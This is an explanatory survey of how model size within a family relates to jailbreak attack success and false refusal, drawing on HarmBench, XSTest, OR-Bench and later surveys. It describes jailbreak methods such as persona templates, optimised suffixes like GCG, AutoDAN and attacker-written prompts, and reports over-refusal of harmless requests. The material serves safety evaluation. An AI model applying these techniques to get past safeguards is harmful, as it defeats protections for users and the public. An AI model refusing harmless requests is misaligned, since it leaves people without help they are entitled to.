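# Model size, jailbreak resistance and false refusal: comparisons within model families

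## What a comparison within one model family measures

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or fraud, and to answer the rest. After this training, a model may still comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Knowing whether more capable models make fewer of both kinds of error would help people choose between a cheap small model and an expensive large one, and would inform what to expect of safety training as models improve. Researchers most often study this by comparing models of several sizes that one developer has trained in largely the same way.

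A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer releases together and trains with largely the same data and policies. A model's size is its number of parameters, the weights it learns during training. The "8B" in "Llama 3.1 8B", for example, means 8 billion parameters. Some companies do not publish this number, so for their models, size can only mean the tier that the name and price imply. Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by processing a very large collection of it. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

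### The two errors and how researchers count them

False refusal, or over-refusal, is the refusal of a harmless request, usually one that looks harmful. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, because the request contains the word "kill". *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions of this sort and 200 harmful counterparts that differ by small edits, such as "kill a person". The false refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. Meta's Llama 2 70B, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs.

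To measure the opposite error, a tester has to distinguish direct requests from jailbreaks. A direct request asks for something harmful in plain words, with nothing added. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model carry out a harmful request that it would refuse in plain form. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a plain harmful prompt into an altered one. A tester can therefore give a model the same request with and without the alteration to see what effect the alteration has.

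The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that a model complies with. Jailbreak robustness is resistance to jailbreaks, which researchers measure as a low ASR. A judge, usually a program or a second language model, labels each response as a refusal, a harmless answer or a harmful answer.

Comparisons of size depend on what counts as a success and how many tries each attack gets. For most requests, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used test set, counts a model's clear attempt to comply as a success even if the result is faulty, such as code that does not run. Without this rule, a small model that tries to help and fails would look safer than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They found a published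 comparison in which one attack method got 392 tries per request and another got only one. Two models' rates are comparable only if both models face the same kind of attack with the same number of tries, and if the judge is equally accurate on both.

### Moving the threshold and telling requests apart

Neither the attack success rate (ASR) nor the false refusal rate means much alone. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but, as Röttger and colleagues point out, is useless. If a new model refuses more harmful requests than an old one, it may have become better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may refuse more requests of every kind.

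We can picture a model as scoring each request by how suspicious it looks and refusing those that score above a refusal threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because some harmless requests look suspicious and some harmful ones look innocent. Discrimination is how well the scores separate the two groups, regardless of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the same picture using signal detection theory, which models an observer deciding whether a signal is present. In that theory, discrimination is called sensitivity and is measured as the distance between the two groups' average scores in units of their spread, and the threshold is called the criterion.

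To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart and the threshold halfway between them. The model then complies with about 16% of the harmful requests and refuses about 16% of the harmless ones. If the threshold is lowered by one standard deviation, the model complies with only 2% of the harmful requests but refuses half of the harmless ones. If post-training instead moves the centres three standard deviations apart, with the threshold still halfway between them, both errors fall to about 7%. A test that used only harmful requests would show an improvement in both cases, and a larger one when the threshold was lowered, even though the model had become no better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

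Real models behave like this too. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached an empty white picture to requests that never mention a picture and sent them to 17 open models that accept both images and text. The picture carries no information about whether a request is harmful, yet refusals changed. One small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, went from refusing 90.1% of harmful requests to 96.8%, but its false refusal rate also rose, from 40.0% to 74.1%. The first change might look like a gain in safety if it were reported alone. Another model refused fewer harmful and harmless requests. The study had 22 settings, counting models with an optional reasoning mode separately with it on and off. Both refusal rates changed clearly in 14 of those settings, and in all 14 they changed in the same direction.

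A change of system prompt has a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same test requests under system prompts with different priorities. Every model had a lower refusal threshold under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. Discrimination moved much less, and wording the instructions more explicitly made the models readier to refuse without reliably improving it. The models themselves, on the other hand, differed a great deal in discrimination, and also in where their thresholds lay. (Gupta and Tanwisuth infer discrimination from refusals alone, so a model that recognises a harmful request and offers a safe alternative gets no credit for it. They also tested the three proprietary models on only about 30 requests each.)

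A larger model might differ from a smaller one in the same family only in how readily it refuses, as if the system prompt had been changed, or it might be better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing the same models on both kinds of prompt.

### The robustness–helpfulness frontier

A model's robustness–helpfulness frontier is the lowest false refusal rate its developer can attain at each level of jailbreak robustness, across all the ways of setting the model's refusals. Changing the refusal threshold moves the model along this frontier, while better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests shifts the frontier itself, so that the same robustness comes with fewer false refusals.

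A released model gives only one point, and that point may not lie on the frontier, because clumsy post-training can leave a model worse on both counts than it needed to be. Some defences also increase false refusals. *ASGuard* (2025) compares methods for hardening a 2024 Llama 3.1 model, and one of them, Circuit Breaker, reduced the attack success rate to 0%. But the hardened model refused so many harmless requests that its score on the paper's other axis fell to 30.6, compared with 71.8 for the paper's own method.

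*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), the largest early comparison of the trade-off, plotted 32 models from eight families by how many harmful and how many harmless prompts each refused. An ideal model would refuse all of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and few came near that. The two refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings), so the models that refused the most harmful prompts were mostly those that refused the most harmless ones. Across successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023 and 2024, the refusal rate on a set of difficult harmless prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, and the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. These models are old, and the correlation describes how developers had set them rather than what was attainable.

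The frontier depends on the attack as well as the model, and the harmful prompts in that plot were direct requests. A jailbreak can make a harmful request look less suspicious, or otherwise keep the model from refusing one that does look suspicious. A model that separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when they are direct may therefore still fail when the harmful ones are disguised.

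### Why researchers hold the family fixed

Models from different developers differ in more than capability. Each company has its own refusal policy, safety data and training methods, and any of these can outweigh the effect of size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven small open models and reports an ASR of 62.0% for the 7B Mistral, about twice the 30.8% for a 3B Llama. This gap is not good evidence that greater capability made the larger model less safe, because it could reflect policy choices unrelated to capability. Röttger and colleagues report that Mistral said in 2023 that it had deliberately left its first 7B chat model unmoderated.

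Models of nearly equal size from different families can have very different ASRs. In Pal (2026), *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, the same jailbreaks had an ASR of 25.4% against Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 53.8% against Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Part of that gap may depend on how the judge scores incoherent replies, but the difference of 0.8 billion parameters is unlikely to explain any of it. Models from different families also differ in training data and other choices made by their developers. For that reason, *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), on what compressed models forget, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), on interventions inside a model, both compare models within families.

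Comparing models within one family removes most differences in safety policy and training. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five models, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, with one set of safety policies and a common approach to pretraining and post-training. If the 31B model refuses fewer harmless requests than the 2.3B model, a different company policy cannot be the reason. The most controlled case is Pythia, a set of research models. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) notes that Pythia's developers used identical data and an identical procedure and varied only the parameter count. However, they gave the models no safety post-training, so there are no refusals to compare, and the families that do refuse are less well controlled.

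These comparisons use size as a proxy for capability, which works fairly well within one generation of models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad, multi-subject exam, the Gemma 4 models score 60.0, 69.4, 77.2, 82.6 and 85.2 in order of total size. The fourth model has 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them at each step, and it would come second if the models were ranked by parameters used per step. Size fails as a proxy across generations. Google DeepMind reports that the smallest Gemma 4 roughly matches the 27B model of the previous generation, so comparing an old large model with a new small one is a poor test of the effect of size.

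Some training details still differ between members of a family. For example, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from larger models into smaller ones. Even identically trained models can fail on different jailbreaks, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

### Four kinds of test prompt

The measured effect of model size depends heavily on which prompts the testers send. Direct requests test whether post-training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests that are stated plainly. They are a weak test of robustness because the testers haven't tried to get around the refusal.

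Fixed jailbreak templates are prewritten texts with a slot for any harmful request. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), they may assign the model a fictional persona, restrict the style of its answer or put the request into a structured format. They let researchers give every member of a family exactly the same prompts. Pal, for example, sent each model 400 plain requests and then the same requests inside published templates. But published templates can end up in safety training. Chang and colleagues found some of their benchmark prompts in the post-training data of their own models and had to remove them from the test. A low ASR on old templates may therefore partly reflect the model's familiarity with them.

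Optimised strings come from a search program that uses a model's internal workings to find text, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes the model more likely to comply. The search needs access to the weights and is slow. Mazeika and colleagues put one leading method at 20 minutes for a single test prompt on a 7B model. Testers can run a fresh search on every model in a family, so that each faces prompts made for its own weaknesses, or they can search on one model and reuse the strings on the others. Both procedures yield an attack success rate, but reused strings test only whether a weakness carries over, so a model may resist them even though a fresh search would succeed.

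The fourth kind is an attack written by another language model. The attacking model writes a prompt and, in more elaborate methods, revises it based on the target's responses. The resulting ASR depends on both models. A target that resists an attacker from 2024 may not resist one from 2026, and a large model's advantage over a smaller one in the same family may shrink or grow as the attacker improves.

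### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from benchmark surveys, in which outside researchers send the same prompts to many released models and compare sizes within each family. Surveys cover the models that people use, but the researchers can't control how the developer trained them. In controlled training runs, researchers post-train models of several sizes themselves with one recipe, and can keep the safety data identical. Cost usually limits these runs to fairly small models.

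Developers also publish refusal rates for the small and large tiers of their own product lines. These are often the only figures for the most capable models. However, the developer chooses the test prompts, and outsiders may not know the tiers' parameter counts or how their training differed.

Repeat-training studies hold size constant by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Chang and colleagues trained 150 models this way, each with one billion parameters. The differences among such copies indicate how much two models can differ by chance, which a survey that tests one small and one large model cannot measure.

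## The HarmBench finding that robustness does not depend on size

In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models were no harder to jailbreak than smaller models from the same family. This revised an earlier finding, from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The models tested in the 2024 paper date from 2023 and are long out of date, but later papers still cite the result as evidence that size does not matter. The paper lists attack success rates (ASRs) for each model and attack, so readers can check how well the claim fits the data.

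### How HarmBench counts a success

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, each a description of something that a public model should not do. Of these, 110 include an image. Mazeika and colleagues divide the other 400 into 200 "standard" behaviours, which are self-contained requests; 100 "contextual" ones, which come with a passage of text that the request refers to; and 100 that ask for copyrighted books or song lyrics. The contextual requests are more specific and harder to satisfy without a model. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 of them and found none, whereas the same kind of search found answers for half of a sample from AdvBench, an older test set.

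The researchers ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, 24 of them open. Sixteen of the methods apply to text-only models. One is the direct request, used as a baseline. Seven search for optimised strings. The best known, GCG, repeatedly adjusts a suffix added to the request to make the target model more likely to begin a compliant answer. Six use a second language model to write the prompts. The remaining two start from jailbreak templates written by people. One uses the templates unchanged, and the other, AutoDAN, evolves them with a search program.

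The researchers used greedy decoding for all models, which always selects the most probable next token, so the same prompt always produced the same response. They also fixed the length of the responses at 512 tokens, because they found that this setting alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the simple word-matching judges of earlier work. Their judge for everything except copyright is a Llama 2 13B model that they fine-tuned. It agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set.

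HarmBench counts incompetent attempts as successes, which affects comparisons between model sizes. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a small and a large model each try to write malware in 40 cases out of 100, and that the small model's program works in 10 of those cases and the large model's in 30. HarmBench's rule gives both an ASR of 40%. A judge that required working programs would report 10% and 30%, and the larger model would look less safe. HarmBench's rule measures willingness, which refusal training is meant to change, and leaves out ability. Estimating how much damage each model could do would take the rule that requires working programs.

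The separation is not perfect. Mazeika and colleagues do not count vague or very short responses as successful attacks, and for coding requests they also rule out responses that contain no code. A model too weak to produce a specific answer or the requested code therefore counts as having resisted.

The judge also makes mistakes, and these can differ between models. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied it to 1,040 responses that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B gave under GCG. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the responses as successful attacks. The HarmBench judge missed 21 of these and counted 6 that the researcher had not. It put the ASR at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% under the human labels. Those labels may also contain errors, since they came from only one annotator. Still, a gap of two or three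 points between models in HarmBench's tables could come from the judge's errors.

### The claim, and averages for six families

Mazeika and colleagues report "no correlation between robustness and model size within model families". They illustrate this with a chart of four attack methods on six families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differs a great deal between families, so they conclude that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

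The published tables include six families with two or three model sizes each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Baichuan 2, Qwen, Koala and Orca 2. They also include Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, but these differ in architecture as well as size. The table below gives the unweighted mean ASR over all 16 text methods for the two smaller sizes in each family. These means and all other averages in the rest of this section were calculated from the published tables and do not appear in the paper.

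| Family | Sizes | Standard behaviours (%) | Contextual behaviours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B | 7.0, 6.3 | 18.1, 17.1 |
| Qwen Chat | 7B, 14B | 40.4, 38.0 | 52.1, 52.3 |
| Baichuan 2 | 7B, 13B | 46.2, 53.6 | 57.7, 60.1 |
| Vicuna | 7B, 13B | 53.4, 45.7 | 63.4, 58.8 |
| Orca 2 | 7B, 13B | 56.0, 51.4 | 66.4, 72.1 |
| Koala | 7B, 13B | 65.0, 63.7 | 57.8, 65.8 |

On standard behaviours, the larger model has the lower ASR in five of the six families, but the average change is a drop of only 1.6 points. On contextual behaviours, the larger model has the higher ASR in four families, and the average change is a rise of 1.8 points. These changes don't look like an effect of size, and the differences between families are much larger. Among the 7B models, the mean ASR on standard behaviours ranges from 7% to 65%, while no family changes by more than 8 points between its two sizes.

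The means hide large changes on single attacks. On standard behaviours, UAT, one of the optimised-string methods, had an ASR of 30.5% against Baichuan 2 7B and 66.0% against the 13B model. For AutoPrompt, another of these methods, ASR fell from 75.5% against the smaller Vicuna model to 47.0% against the larger one. A study that used only one of these attacks could have reported a strong effect of size in either direction.

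### Llama 2 from 7B to 70B

Llama 2 Chat is the only family in the tables that spans a tenfold range of sizes and was tested against every text attack. The next table breaks down its averages by kind of attack. Each cell in the first four rows is the sum of the published ASRs for one kind of attack, and the last row is the total divided by 16.

| | Standard 7B | Standard 13B | Standard 70B | Contextual 7B | Contextual 13B | Contextual 70B |
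|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven optimised-string methods | 91.3 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 194.2 | 165.4 | 223.2 |
| Six methods using a language model | 20.5 | 34.7 | 25.9 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 139.4 |
| Two methods using human templates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 12.5 |
| Direct request | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Total | 112.4 | 100.3 | 99.1 | 289.7 | 273.7 | 384.1 |
| Mean ASR (%) | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 24.0 |

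The direct request is not strictly a jailbreak, but the pattern is the same without it. The means are then 7.5%, 6.7% and 6.6% on standard behaviours and 19.1%, 17.6% and 25.0% on contextual ones.

The results on standard behaviours support the claim, since a tenfold increase in size changed the mean ASR by less than one point. On contextual behaviours, the 70B model was somewhat easier to attack than the smaller models, and its ASR was higher than the 7B model's under 15 of the 16 methods. That count is less conclusive than it sounds because all 16 methods used the same 100 behaviours. If the 70B model happened to be especially vulnerable on a few of them, its ASR could have risen under many attacks at once. A single ASR near 20% on 100 behaviours has a standard error of about 4 points.

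More than half of the rise from 7B to 70B comes from the attacks that use a language model. The largest part comes from a set of prompts that the researchers developed against GPT-4 and reused on every other model. These prompts had an ASR of 21.2% on the 7B model, 15.2% on the 13B model and 42.4% on the 70B model. Prompts tuned to a strong model may work best on another strong model, but this explanation is at best incomplete, because in the Qwen family the same prompts worked slightly less well on the largest model than on the smallest.

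Meta's training method is also a reason to expect Llama 2 models of different sizes to behave alike. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the family, explains that at one stage of post-training the developers generated several answers to each prompt with the 70B model, kept the one that a scoring model rated best, and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on those answers. The 7B and 13B models thus learned partly by imitating the 70B model, presumably including its refusals. If small models from this family are as robust as large ones, that may show that a large model's refusals can be passed down to small ones. It doesn't show whether a small model trained without a larger one's help would have done as well.

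### Qwen under different attacks

Qwen is the other family with a model of about 70B. Under the human-written jailbreak templates, its ASR over all 400 text behaviours rises with size, from 24.6% at 7B to 29.0% at 14B and 37.8% at 72B. Some of this increase comes from the copyright requests, but the ASR still rises with size when they are excluded, from 32.3% to 37.0% and 45.4%.

Under AutoDAN, which evolves similar templates, the ASR on standard behaviours was 62.5%, 64.5% and 31.5%. The largest model looks by far the most robust on these behaviours, but its ASR on contextual behaviours under the same attack was the highest of the three.

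Ten of the 16 text methods have results for all three Qwen models. The average ASR over those ten falls slightly with size on standard behaviours, from 40.4% to 37.4% to 35.3%. On contextual behaviours it is 54.3%, 54.6% and 50.7%, so Llama 2's rise on contextual behaviours does not appear in Qwen.

For these two families, "no correlation" fairly describes the average over many attacks, but not the results of particular attacks, where size sometimes made a difference of 10 or even 30 points. Whether larger models were more or less robust depended on the attack and the type of request.

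### Why copyright requests behave differently

Mazeika and colleagues name one exception to their claim. On copyright behaviours, the ASR increases in the largest models. In the Llama 2 family, the mean ASR over the 16 methods is 1.3% at 7B, 3.9% at 13B and 5.2% at 70B. In the Qwen family, the ASR rises with model size even for direct requests, from 4% to 10% and then 26%.

HarmBench judges copyright cases differently, counting actual reproduction of the text rather than attempts, because an attempt to reproduce a novel is hard to tell from an attempt to write in the same style. It detects reproduction by comparing overlapping chunks of the output with chunks of the original. A model that has not memorised the text will therefore pass even if it is willing to reproduce it. HarmBench suggests that smaller models could not recite the works.

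Later evidence fits that explanation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some completely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

The copyright requests make up a quarter of the text behaviours, enough to create a trend in the overall figures. Over all 400 behaviours, Qwen's ASR for direct requests rises with model size, from 13.0% to 16.5% and 18.3%. Without the copyright requests, the figures are 16.0%, 18.7% and 15.7%, with no consistent rise. Comparisons of model sizes that use HarmBench's overall scores therefore measure memorisation of copyrighted text as well as refusal.

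### Same base model, different post-training

If size explains little, something else must explain the differences between families. Three of the 13B models in the tables allow an unusually well-controlled comparison, because they all start from the same pretrained Llama 2 and differ only in what their developers did afterwards.

Meta put its own chat version through several kinds of safety training. Annotators wrote prompts designed to produce unsafe answers, along with safe responses for the model to learn from. Meta then used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for safety, and also trained the model on answers it had given when instructed to be safe. More than 350 people attacked successive versions. Vicuna v1.5 had much simpler training. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared on the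 website ShareGPT. The card mentions no separate safety training. Mazeika and colleagues note that the developers of the third model, Orca 2, did not explicitly consider safety in fine-tuning.

Under GCG, the ASR over all text behaviours was 30.0% for Llama 2 13B Chat, 67.0% for Vicuna 13B and 50.7% for Orca 2 13B. The gap between Llama 2 and the other two was wider with human-written templates, at 1.7%, 40.0% and 42.4% respectively. Across all 16 methods on standard behaviours, the three models averaged 6.3%, 45.7% and 51.4%. Changing the post-training at a constant size thus moved the mean by about 40 points or more, compared with less than one point for changing the size of Llama 2 Chat from 7B to 70B.

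Vicuna complied with only 13.5% of the direct standard requests, so it had learned to refuse some requests, perhaps from the chatbot answers in its training conversations. Jailbreaks overcame most of its refusals. AutoDAN, for example, succeeded on 82.5% of the same behaviours against Vicuna, but on none of them against Llama 2 13B Chat.

An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Mistral 7B to refuse prompts that GCG kept updating during training. The ASR under GCG was 5.5% for the resulting model, compared with 69.5% for Zephyr 7B, which other developers had fine-tuned from the same base model to be helpful. The training gave much less protection against TAP, in which a language model writes and refines the prompts. The ASR under TAP was 60.8%, compared with 66.5% for Zephyr.

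These comparisons show how much post-training affects the ASR, but not whether it made the models better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, because HarmBench has no harmless prompts. Some of Llama 2 Chat's advantage may come from refusing more of everything, since the 70B version also refused many of the harmless questions in XSTest. Meta found that false refusals became more common as it added safety data, especially on prompts that contained words such as "bomb". Two sizes with equal ASRs might also have quite different false refusal rates, so the larger one might be the better model even though these tables don't show it.

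### How far the evidence reaches

Four of the six families contain only a 7B and a 13B model, which is less than a doubling in size. If every tenfold increase in size lowered the ASR by 10 points, going from 7B to 13B would lower it by only about 2.7 points. The families in HarmBench vary by more than that in both directions, for reasons unrelated to a general trend. Those four families therefore could not have revealed a moderate effect of size, and their flat results are weak evidence against one.

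The evidence that the finding holds over a wider range of sizes comes from Llama 2 and Qwen. The largest Qwen model has no results for six of the seven optimised-string methods, all of which require a search on the target model. Llama 2 Chat is therefore the only family with results for the full set of attacks on a model larger than 14B. It also had the lowest ASRs of the six families, so a larger model had little room to improve on standard behaviours, and its smaller models had learned from the largest.

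The six HarmBench families include no model smaller than 7B. Pal, who included models down to 0.5B, found that the attack success rate fell steeply as model size increased within both the Llama and Qwen families.

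## Later surveys, from half a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 include models far smaller than HarmBench's smallest, which have 7B parameters, and their results disagree. In one, the attack success rate (ASR) falls steeply as models get larger. In another, which covers several dozen models of up to 5B, size and average ASR are almost unrelated. In a third, middle-sized models are the easiest to attack, and in a fourth, the ASR of one well-known attack rises with size. Some models appear in more than one survey, which makes it possible to check some of the explanations for the disagreement.

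### A steep fall under jailbreak templates

Pal tested twelve models, from the 0.5B Qwen2.5 to the 671B DeepSeek-V3. Each model received 400 requests, first directly and then inside templates. The requests were split equally among five categories, including fraud and cybercrime. Six of the models belong to two families, both released in 2024.

| Model | ASR, direct (%) | ASR, in templates (%) | Rise (points) | Odds multiplied by |
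|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 59.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 42.4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 49.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 43.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 |

With 400 prompts, sampling error is at most about 5 points in either direction, far too small to explain the fall in either family. Most of the other large models also had low ASRs under templates: 12.0% for DeepSeek-V3, 13.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.4% for the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exception was Mixtral 8x7B, the oldest model in the survey, at 41.0%. It has 47B parameters but uses only about 13B for each token.

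Rises in percentage points are hard to compare between models that start from different levels, so Pal also compared the odds of success, which are the share of successes divided by the share of failures. Qwen2.5 7B complied with 8.8% of the direct requests, so its odds were 8.8/91.2, or about 0.096. Inside templates, they were 51.2/48.8, or about 1.05, which is 10.9 times as high. For the 72B model, the odds rose from 1.8/98.2 to 12.6/87.4, a factor of 7.9. The natural logarithm of this factor is the log-odds shift, which is 2.39 for the 7B model and 2.06 for the 72B. These shifts are fairly similar, even though the rises of 42 and 11 points in the fourth column suggest that templates do much more damage to small models.

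Across all twelve models, the shift lies between 1.7 and 2.9. The largest factor is still three times the smallest, but the rises in points differ almost eightfold.

The refusal threshold is one possible explanation for the similarity. Suppose a template makes every harmful request look less suspicious by the same amount. Requests that scored just above a model's threshold then fall below it, and the model complies. The 72B model's threshold is so low that few harmful requests score near it, so few get through. More requests score near the 7B model's threshold, so many more get through, even though the template lowered the scores equally. If the scores follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, and have the same spread in both models, the log-odds of compliance rise by exactly the same amount. Pal did not test this explanation.

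Much of the difference between small and large models is present without a jailbreak. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the smallest and largest models under direct requests is 70% of the gap under jailbreak templates for Qwen2.5 and 77% for Llama. Pal sent no harmless prompts, so the larger models may do better because they refuse more readily, rather than because they are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

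Templates may work slightly better against small models, but errors by the judge could explain most of the difference. The average shift was 2.33 for small models and 2.00 for large ones. The large models complied with so few direct requests that a few errors could noticeably change their average. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, complied with 1.8%, or about 7 of 400. If the judge caught 90% of real successes and wrongly flagged 1% of other responses, the corrected averages would be 2.59 for small models and 2.56 for large ones. Pal assumed these error rates rather than measuring them.

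### Serving and judging problems in that survey

Pal ran the models below 8B on a free cloud GPU, with their weights compressed to 4 bits each, and used hosted services for the larger ones. Compression can alter refusals, and a hosting company may filter requests or use different sampling settings. Any difference between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B could therefore come from how they were run as well as from their size. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B also belong to different model generations. Running one model both ways would show how much the setup matters, but Pal did not do this.

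The smaller steps, from 0.5B to 7B in Qwen2.5 and from 1B to 3B in Llama, don't have this problem, because Pal ran all four models locally. The main concern here is the judge. One person rechecked about 80 responses per model, and agreement with the judge was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. It was 0.91 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.71 for the 0.5B model. Across the twelve models, agreement fell as ASR rose, with a correlation of −0.96.

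Small models also gave many responses that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. These made up 31.1% of responses for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 12.3% for the 7B and 1.4% for the 72B. The judge counted some of them as successes. As a stress test, Pal subtracted the full share of unclear responses from each model's ASR. This leaves Qwen2.5 with ASRs of 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%, from smallest to largest, and Llama with 40.9%, 36.4% and 15.3%.

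This correction is harsh, but it almost removes the fall from 0.5B to 7B. The drop to the 70B class remains, but there the way the models are served changes along with size. Both halves of the trend are therefore uncertain, although an error that explained one would not explain the other.

### Several dozen small models

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first tested 63 models of up to 7 billion parameters, from 15 families, in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* A later version covers 59 models, from 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and adds two larger ones for comparison. It uses 70 harmful questions in 14 categories, both as direct requests and with eleven kinds of jailbreak.

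Families again differed widely. In the paper's grouping, Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3, MiniCPM and the small distilled DeepSeek model had average ASRs below 40%. The others, including StableLM, SmolLM and TinyLlama, complied with more than half of the direct requests.

Over the 59 small models, the rank correlation between size and average ASR was +0.11, indistinguishable from zero. It was positive for two attacks, at +0.44 for AutoDAN, which evolves human-written templates, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which adds a searched suffix to a template. Both remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. But these correlations pool all the families, so differences between developers could hide an effect of size or make one appear where there is none.

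In the Qwen3 family, released in 2025, the effect of size depends on the attack. The ASR for direct requests falls from 35.7% at 0.6B to 24.3% at 1.7B, 22.9% at 4B and 20.0% at 14B. Under SimpleAdaptive, it rises from 41.4% to 60.0%, 70.0% and 95.7% across the same four models. With 70 questions, a single percentage has a standard error of about 5 or 6 points, so the fall is only modestly larger than chance would produce, while the rise is far larger.

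StableLM 2 shows a similar reversal. Its 1.6B chat model complied with 75.7% of the direct requests and its 12B model with 18.6%, but under AutoDAN the attack success rate rose from 65.7% for the smaller model to 85.7% for the larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following the complicated instructions in some jailbreaks.

In most of the small families, the larger model had a higher ASR averaged over all the methods. SmolLM2's average rose from 33.3% at 135 million parameters to 52.8% at 1.7 billion, and Gemma 3's from 20.1% at 270 million to 38.8% at 1 billion. In Qwen3 and MiniCPM, the larger model's average was slightly lower.

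By Pal's account, a 2025 study by Yi and colleagues found that most small models were weaker than large ones, and that safety was more closely related to size under jailbreaks than under direct requests. That study covered about a fifth as many small models. The Qwen3 and StableLM results are nearly the opposite, since the larger models have a clear advantage only on direct requests and the simpler attacks.

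### Middle-sized models in JailBound

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models from 13 families. A fine-tuned language model wrote one attack prompt for each of 169 combinations of harm, setting and style of attack. A search program then altered the prompts to make a compliant answer more likely.

The researchers ran the search separately on each open model, and also ran it once on Qwen2.5 14B and sent the resulting prompts to all the others. The table below compares the results of both approaches with those of the original prompts. Its last two columns come from the version of the search that aims for the highest success on the model being searched.

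| Family and sizes | ASR, prompts as first written (%) | ASR, search on each model (%) | ASR, prompts from Qwen2.5 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 14.2, 5.8, 18.2, 18.8, 16.4, 9.5 | 38.4, 19.8, 51.2, 57.8, 71.6, 26.4 | 28.8, 40.5, 29.9, 31.5, –, 48.4 |
| Qwen3.5: 0.8B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 10.4, 19.2, 35.4, 15.8 | 28.2, 52.4, 71.6, 45.0 | 33.7, 40.4, 52.7, 41.1 |
| Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 6.4, 16.8, 22.4, 12.2 | 24.4, 46.0, 65.4, 37.4 | 27.5, 28.6, 36.7, 33.5 |
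| Llama 3.1 and 3.2: 1B, 3B, 8B, 11B | 12.4, 15.6, 21.4, 23.8 | 31.4, 44.6, 61.2, 65.0 | 43.9, 21.5, 34.1, 18.8 |

(The table omits a 9B Gemma 3 entry, which matches no size in Google's original release, and a Qwen3.5 model that uses only part of its weights at each step.)

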